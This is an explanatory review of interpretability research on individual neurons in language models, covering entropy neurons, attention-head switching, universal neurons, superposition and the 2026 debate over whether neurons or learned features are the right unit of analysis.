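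Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a well-calibrated probability. Lad and colleagues tested this idea by training probes to predict whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". Probes that used groups of these neurons predicted this better than probes that used any single one. This result fits the explanation, but probes with more inputs usually do better anyway.

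Researchers can also compare a neuron's output weights with its input weights. If they point the same way, the neuron adds more of what it detects, and if they point in opposite directions, it removes what it detects. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that neurons active on nearly every token mostly remove what they detect, but couldn't explain why. These neurons are rarely universal and sit mainly in the first quarter of the network. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined 12 newer models and found a different pattern, in which neurons in early-middle layers tend to strengthen what they detect and those in late layers tend to remove it. They suggest that the early neurons add detail to concepts and the late ones remove information the model no longer needs. This fits the rise in suppression in late layers,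 but doesn't explain the early neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found.

### A neuron that changes the model's confidence

The team found their strangest neuron, L23.945 (neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium), by looking for large weights rather than by matching neurons across models. Its weights are the 15th largest in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron. A last-layer neuron can influence only the next-token prediction, so it was odd for one with such large weights to have so little apparent effect.

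They proposed that L23.945 acts through the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before the model computes the logits. The neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so the vector hardly changes any logit directly. But it makes the residual stream longer, so the layer norm divides everything by a larger number. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20, so after normalisation the original content is half as large as it would be without the neuron. Three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 would then have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would change from 87%, 12% and 2% to 67%, 24% and 9%, which makes the model less confident but keeps the tokens in the same order.

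Spread-out probabilities have higher entropy, so the team called L23.945 an *entropy neuron*. They fixed its activation at increasingly high values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The layer norm's divisor and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. Another neuron, L22.2882, writes in nearly the opposite direction and has the opposite effect. GPT2-small has a similar pair.

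Gurnee and colleagues had doubts about this account. Forcing a neuron to a high value shows what it can do but not what the model uses it for on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which raising the activation lowered the entropy.

Stolfo, Wu, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in loss, then did the same with the layer norm's divisor held fixed. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. They also found that the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, and that entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions.

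They then gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which models predict very confidently. When the team kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its first-copy average, the entropy of the predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, this slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong, so the model uses at least some of these neurons to hedge.

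The layer norm explanation accounts for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may contribute to the difference, because a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had a more distinct set of ignored dimensions than one trained without it.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested entropy neurons on prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as one stating that Paris is the capital of Italy. Setting 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 to their average activations had a small effect. Of the answers that had relied on learned knowledge, 0.4% switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Of the answers that had matched neither that knowledge nor the prompt, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3%. In Llama-3-8B, entropy neurons had smaller weights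 than other neurons, so a search for large weights would have missed them.

### Neurons that switch off an attention head

An attention head distributes its attention over the current and earlier tokens in shares that must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Heads often put nearly all their attention on the first token, and Gurnee and colleagues suspected that this effectively turns the head off. In GPT2-medium, the median head's output for the first token is 19.4 times smaller than its average output for other tokens. If a head moves from 10% to 90% of its attention on the first token, the contribution from all other tokens falls from 90% to 10%, and the first token adds very little in its place.

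Some neurons seem to operate this switch. A head compares a query, computed from the current token's residual stream, with a key for each available token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. A neuron in an earlier layer can add a vector that makes the query match the first token's key. The team calculated how strongly each neuron's output weights would do this for each head, then tested high-scoring pairs by deleting the neuron's contribution to the head's input. Deleting neuron L4.3594's contribution to head 0 in layer 5 made the head pay less attention to the first token, and the head's output grew. The team gives five more examples, including neurons that switch heads on. These examples show that such neurons exist, but not how much of the switching they do.

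*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) helps explain why a head would need a way to turn off. For a task in which a head should act only after a trigger, the paper proves that a one-layer model with standard attention must put nearly all its attention on the first token whenever there is no trigger. A model whose attention shares needn't add up to 1 can solve the task without concentrating its attention this way.

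### When universal neurons appear, and what happens without them

Nandan and colleagues followed five GPT-2 Small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. At the usual threshold of 0.5, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training. The share rose to 5.56% at 200,000 steps and 5.71% at 300,000. Most universal neurons were thus in place early, though how early is unclear because the first measurement was at 100,000 steps. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% from 2024, because Nandan's team judged universality separately for each pair of models instead of averaging over four.

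Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. In the last two layers the figure was above 90%, while layers 2 to 5 changed the most.

When the team also set universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially and its loss rose, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. Zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect. The size of this contrast is hard to interpret. Nandan and colleagues describe the comparison group as all the non-universal neurons, but it would be very surprising if removing about 94% of the model's neurons barely mattered, because the layers containing them hold most of its parameters. The result is more plausible if they removed a control group as small as the universal one, but universal neurons also have larger weights than their neighbours, which could partly explain their effect. A comparison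 with non-universal neurons of similar weight would show whether recurrence itself predicts importance.

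## Superposition and whether the single neuron is the right unit

Neurons that track French text or a single letter are easy to interpret. In the 2023 paper, Gurnee and colleagues also looked for features that share neurons with other features, and reported what they believed was the first example of this sharing, called superposition, in a full language model. Researchers still disagree about how common superposition is and whether it makes single neurons a poor unit of study, and the debate became much more active in late 2026.

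### Neurons that respond to compound words

Tokens often don't match units of meaning. The tokeniser splits "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard" when no space comes before it, and "social security" is two tokens even though the phrase means something quite different from either word. Earlier research had suggested that a model's first layers combine tokens into a larger vocabulary. If that vocabulary includes every common phrase, it has far more entries than a layer has neurons, so the team expected to find superposition in those first layers.

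Gurnee and collaborators probed for 21 compound words, such as "prime factors" and "living room". For each one they collected 2,000 short passages that ended in the compound, 4,000 that ended in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended in its second word preceded by a different word. For every compound, they found many single neurons that distinguished the first set of passages from the other two almost perfectly.

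But when the team recorded the same neurons on ordinary text, the neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to phrases including "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

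A few such neurons together can still identify a phrase. The team took three neurons from one layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly don't respond to phrases containing only one of the two words. Each neuron responds even more strongly to some unrelated phrases. But the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data, because an unrelated phrase rarely activates all three. The team gives similar examples for all 21 compounds.

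In an idealised case, each phrase activates three neurons at strength 1, and no two phrases share more than one neuron. The sum over a phrase's three neurons is then 3 when that phrase is present and at most 1 when another phrase is, so a cutoff of 2 tells them apart. A layer with 8,192 neurons, as in Pythia-1B, could represent about 11 million such phrases, with each neuron responding to about 4,000 of them. Real activations vary in strength, so the practical limit would be much lower.

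### Why phrases can share neurons cheaply

This scheme works because the phrases don't occur at the same time. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features A and B. In *alternating interference*, only B is present and the model must avoid mistaking it for A. In *simultaneous interference*, both are present and the model must register each at its normal strength.

Suppose a later neuron reads the direction for A, and B's direction overlaps with it by half. The reading is 1 for A alone, 0.5 for B alone and 1.5 for both. If the neuron computes ReLU(2x − 1), where x is the reading, the outputs are 1, 0 and 2. This removes the interference from B when only one feature is present at a time, but when both are present, the output is twice what it is for A alone. To fix this, the neuron would have to give the same output for readings of 1 and 1.5 but a different one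 for 0.5. A ReLU can't do that because its output keeps rising once it is above zero.

Rare, unrelated features almost never occur together, so they mostly cause interference that a threshold can remove. Two-word phrases cause only this kind, because no two of them can end at the same token.

Phrases also produce a clear signal. A neuron can detect "social security" just from the previous token being "social" and the current one being "security". A model may have to add up many weak clues to detect French, so the signal comes in degrees. Weak evidence of French could then look the same as strong interference from something else. This fits the team's findings that compound words are represented in shared neurons in early layers, while languages have apparently dedicated neurons, mostly in middle layers.

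### How strong is the evidence for superposition?

The "social security" result doesn't prove superposition by itself, because a layer with fewer features than neurons could also spread each feature over several neurons. So Gurnee and colleagues also argue that there are more features than neurons, and that features tend to line up with individual neurons when there are enough neurons.

Gurnee and his collaborators argue that models have more features than neurons by pointing to the enormous variety of names, phrases and facts that models handle. They consider this evidently true, but they did not count the features in any layer, which they say a conclusive demonstration requires. A model can also recognise more things than it has neurons by combining neurons with clear meanings. Twenty yes-or-no neurons can distinguish over a million cases, and a model might represent many people through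 combinations of properties such as occupation and nationality. This explanation works less well for "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no obvious properties in common.

To test whether the neurons' own axes matter, the team compared neurons in four early layers of Pythia-1B with random mixes of neurons. They trained one-neuron probes for the compound words on the 100 most promising neurons and kept the best 50 scores, then did the same with mixes from five random bases, which scored lower. Usually one to five neurons stood out for a given compound, followed by many weaker ones. As probes used more neurons, their error fell steadily and then leveled off. The team suggests that the point where it leveled off might indicate how many neurons the model uses for each phrase.

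This is good evidence that the features don't lie along arbitrary directions. But neurons would also beat random mixes in a layer without superposition, so the argument still depends on there being more features than neurons.

The remaining evidence comes from the weights. In every Pythia model, the team multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias. The results were much more strongly negative in roughly the first quarter of the layers. To explain why this might indicate superposition, they describe a way to store n features in two dimensions when only one feature is present at a time. Each feature gets a point on a circle of radius α:

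w_i = (α cos(2πi/n), α sin(2πi/n))

To check for feature j when feature i is present, a neuron takes the dot product of the two points, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

output_j = ReLU(α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b)

The output should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the rest. The hardest features to exclude are its neighbours on the circle, which gives two conditions:

α² + b = 1

α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0

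The solution is α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = 1 − α². For five features, cos 72° is 0.309, so α² = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The feature that is present gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours give 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two give −1.618, which the ReLU turns into 0. So two numbers are enough to recover any of the five features exactly.

With ten features on the circle, α² rises to 5.236 and b falls to −4.236. Tighter packing requires larger weights and more negative biases, which is the pattern the team found in early layers. (The formula they print for the product of weight length and bias actually gives the bias alone, but both become more negative as n grows.)

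Two features present at once on the circle can also interfere so much that both are read as absent and a third, absent feature is read as present. If features 1 and 3 of the five are both present, each gives 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which becomes 0. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, gives 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this is a model of superposition in the residual stream, not among neurons. It compresses features into two dimensions but uses a separate neuron to read out each one. They expect a similar mechanism when there are fewer neurons than features, and call the weight pattern suggestive.

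The 2024 paper gives a reason to be more sceptical, because it found that universal neurons also have large weights and strongly negative biases compared with others in their layer. Gurnee and colleagues took the resulting rare, strong activations as a sign that these neurons are monosemantic. But a neuron that should rarely activate needs a high threshold whether it detects one rare feature or many, so the weights alone can't show whether it is monosemantic.

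### From neurons to learned features

In 2023, Gurnee and his collaborators concluded that superposition is important to how well models perform. They expected that attempts to design models without it would either just hide it or produce models that can't compete. But they thought some high-level features had dedicated neurons, and that work on superposition would be most useful in the early layers.

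The 2024 team was more pessimistic about neurons. They saw the finding that only 1–5% are universal as further evidence that the single neuron is the wrong unit for most of what a network does. That doesn't quite follow, because a neuron can have a clear meaning without a counterpart in other models. For instance, two training runs might divide the same broad feature into different narrow ones. The team also didn't assess how interpretable the other 95–99% were.

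They suggested repeating the search with learned features instead of neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) had already argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many respond to unrelated inputs. Their alternative was the sparse autoencoder, which in its basic form computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

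Here x is the vector of activations, f is a longer list of learned features, and x̂ is an approximation of x computed from f. Training adjusts the weights and biases so that x̂ is close to x while most entries of f are zero. If three neurons jointly represent "social security", the autoencoder can learn a single feature for that combination.

Gurnee also moved in this direction, co-writing Anthropic's 2025 paper on circuit tracing, which uses learned features instead of neurons to trace a model's steps towards an answer.

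Learned features also have drawbacks. The autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the model's behaviour ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. Training the autoencoder also takes computing, and studying a model throughout its training takes still more.

### The 2026 case for neurons

One argument for learned features was that they yield smaller circuits, meaning sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this advantage came largely from an unfair comparison. Earlier studies had compared autoencoders with the output of the MLP layer, after the output weights have mixed the neurons together. When Arora's team used the neurons' activations before this mixing, circuits in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller than those built from the layer's output.

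Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the incorrect one, then set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and measured again:

faithfulness = (score with circuit only − score with nothing) / (score of full model − score with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every component is set to its average. If the full model scores 5, the circuit alone scores 4.6 and nothing scores 1, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The team also checked that setting the circuit's components to their averages destroyed the behaviour. With a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, matching the autoencoder features.

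They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. The team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. But picking neurons by hand makes the circuit look tidier than it is, and the team acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

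Finding a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic, either. If every sentence in the experiment tests subject-verb agreement, the experiment won't reveal a neuron's unrelated roles.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, made the much broader claim that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In the image model InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer had been interpretable. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

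Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He warns that these numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

On this account, many neurons seem to mix unrelated meanings because their meaning broadened during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. It is hard to see how the same process would produce the neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", but the Pythia models have public checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers could check how it developed.

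In the companion study, Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. That test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, which seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, though only where the neuron was strongly active.

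Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. One neuron they cite responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", so this may be another case of a neuron's meaning spreading to a similar word.

### Unrelated inputs, one output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic list the 2023 paper among the sources of the objection that neurons respond to too many unrelated things. They reply that researchers should also look at what a neuron adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases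 they sampled.

A low rate of coinciding features is consistent with the finding that a neuron can respond to many unrelated phrases. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 unrelated features, each present independently on one token in 10,000. When one is present, there is about a 1% chance (1 − 0.9999^99) that at least one other is present too. If the features can never occur together, as with two-word phrases, the chance is zero. A low rate is therefore what one would expect if models share neurons in the way that causes the least interference between features.

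The result does count against one version of superposition, in which a neuron's output weights contain a separate meaning for each phrase. Because those weights are fixed, such a neuron would add all those meanings every time it activated. Shone and Dunlap's low figure suggests that this is uncommon, at least for concepts their method can recognise. The 2023 evidence on compound words covers only what activates the neurons, so some of them may resemble the "John" neuron, which has many triggers and one effect. Examining their output weights would help show whether they do.

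Neurons also seem useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text and found that these neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

### Larger models and unusual text

The result that a model can do without 92.2% of its activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured the share of neurons each model must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Among models that use all their neurons on every token, this share fell with size in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

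But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. That number matters more than the share when explaining a prediction neuron by neuron. The comparison is slightly unfair to large models, because 2.9% of their lower loss is a smaller absolute amount. Still, it shows that a network can become harder to explain in full as it becomes sparser, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

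Another reply concerns the text used to test neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a major reason for studying models' internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Tests on ordinary text can also easily miss rare features that share a neuron with a common one, and a neuron that adds only one concept at a time on such text could still fail to distinguish two features on an input that contains both.
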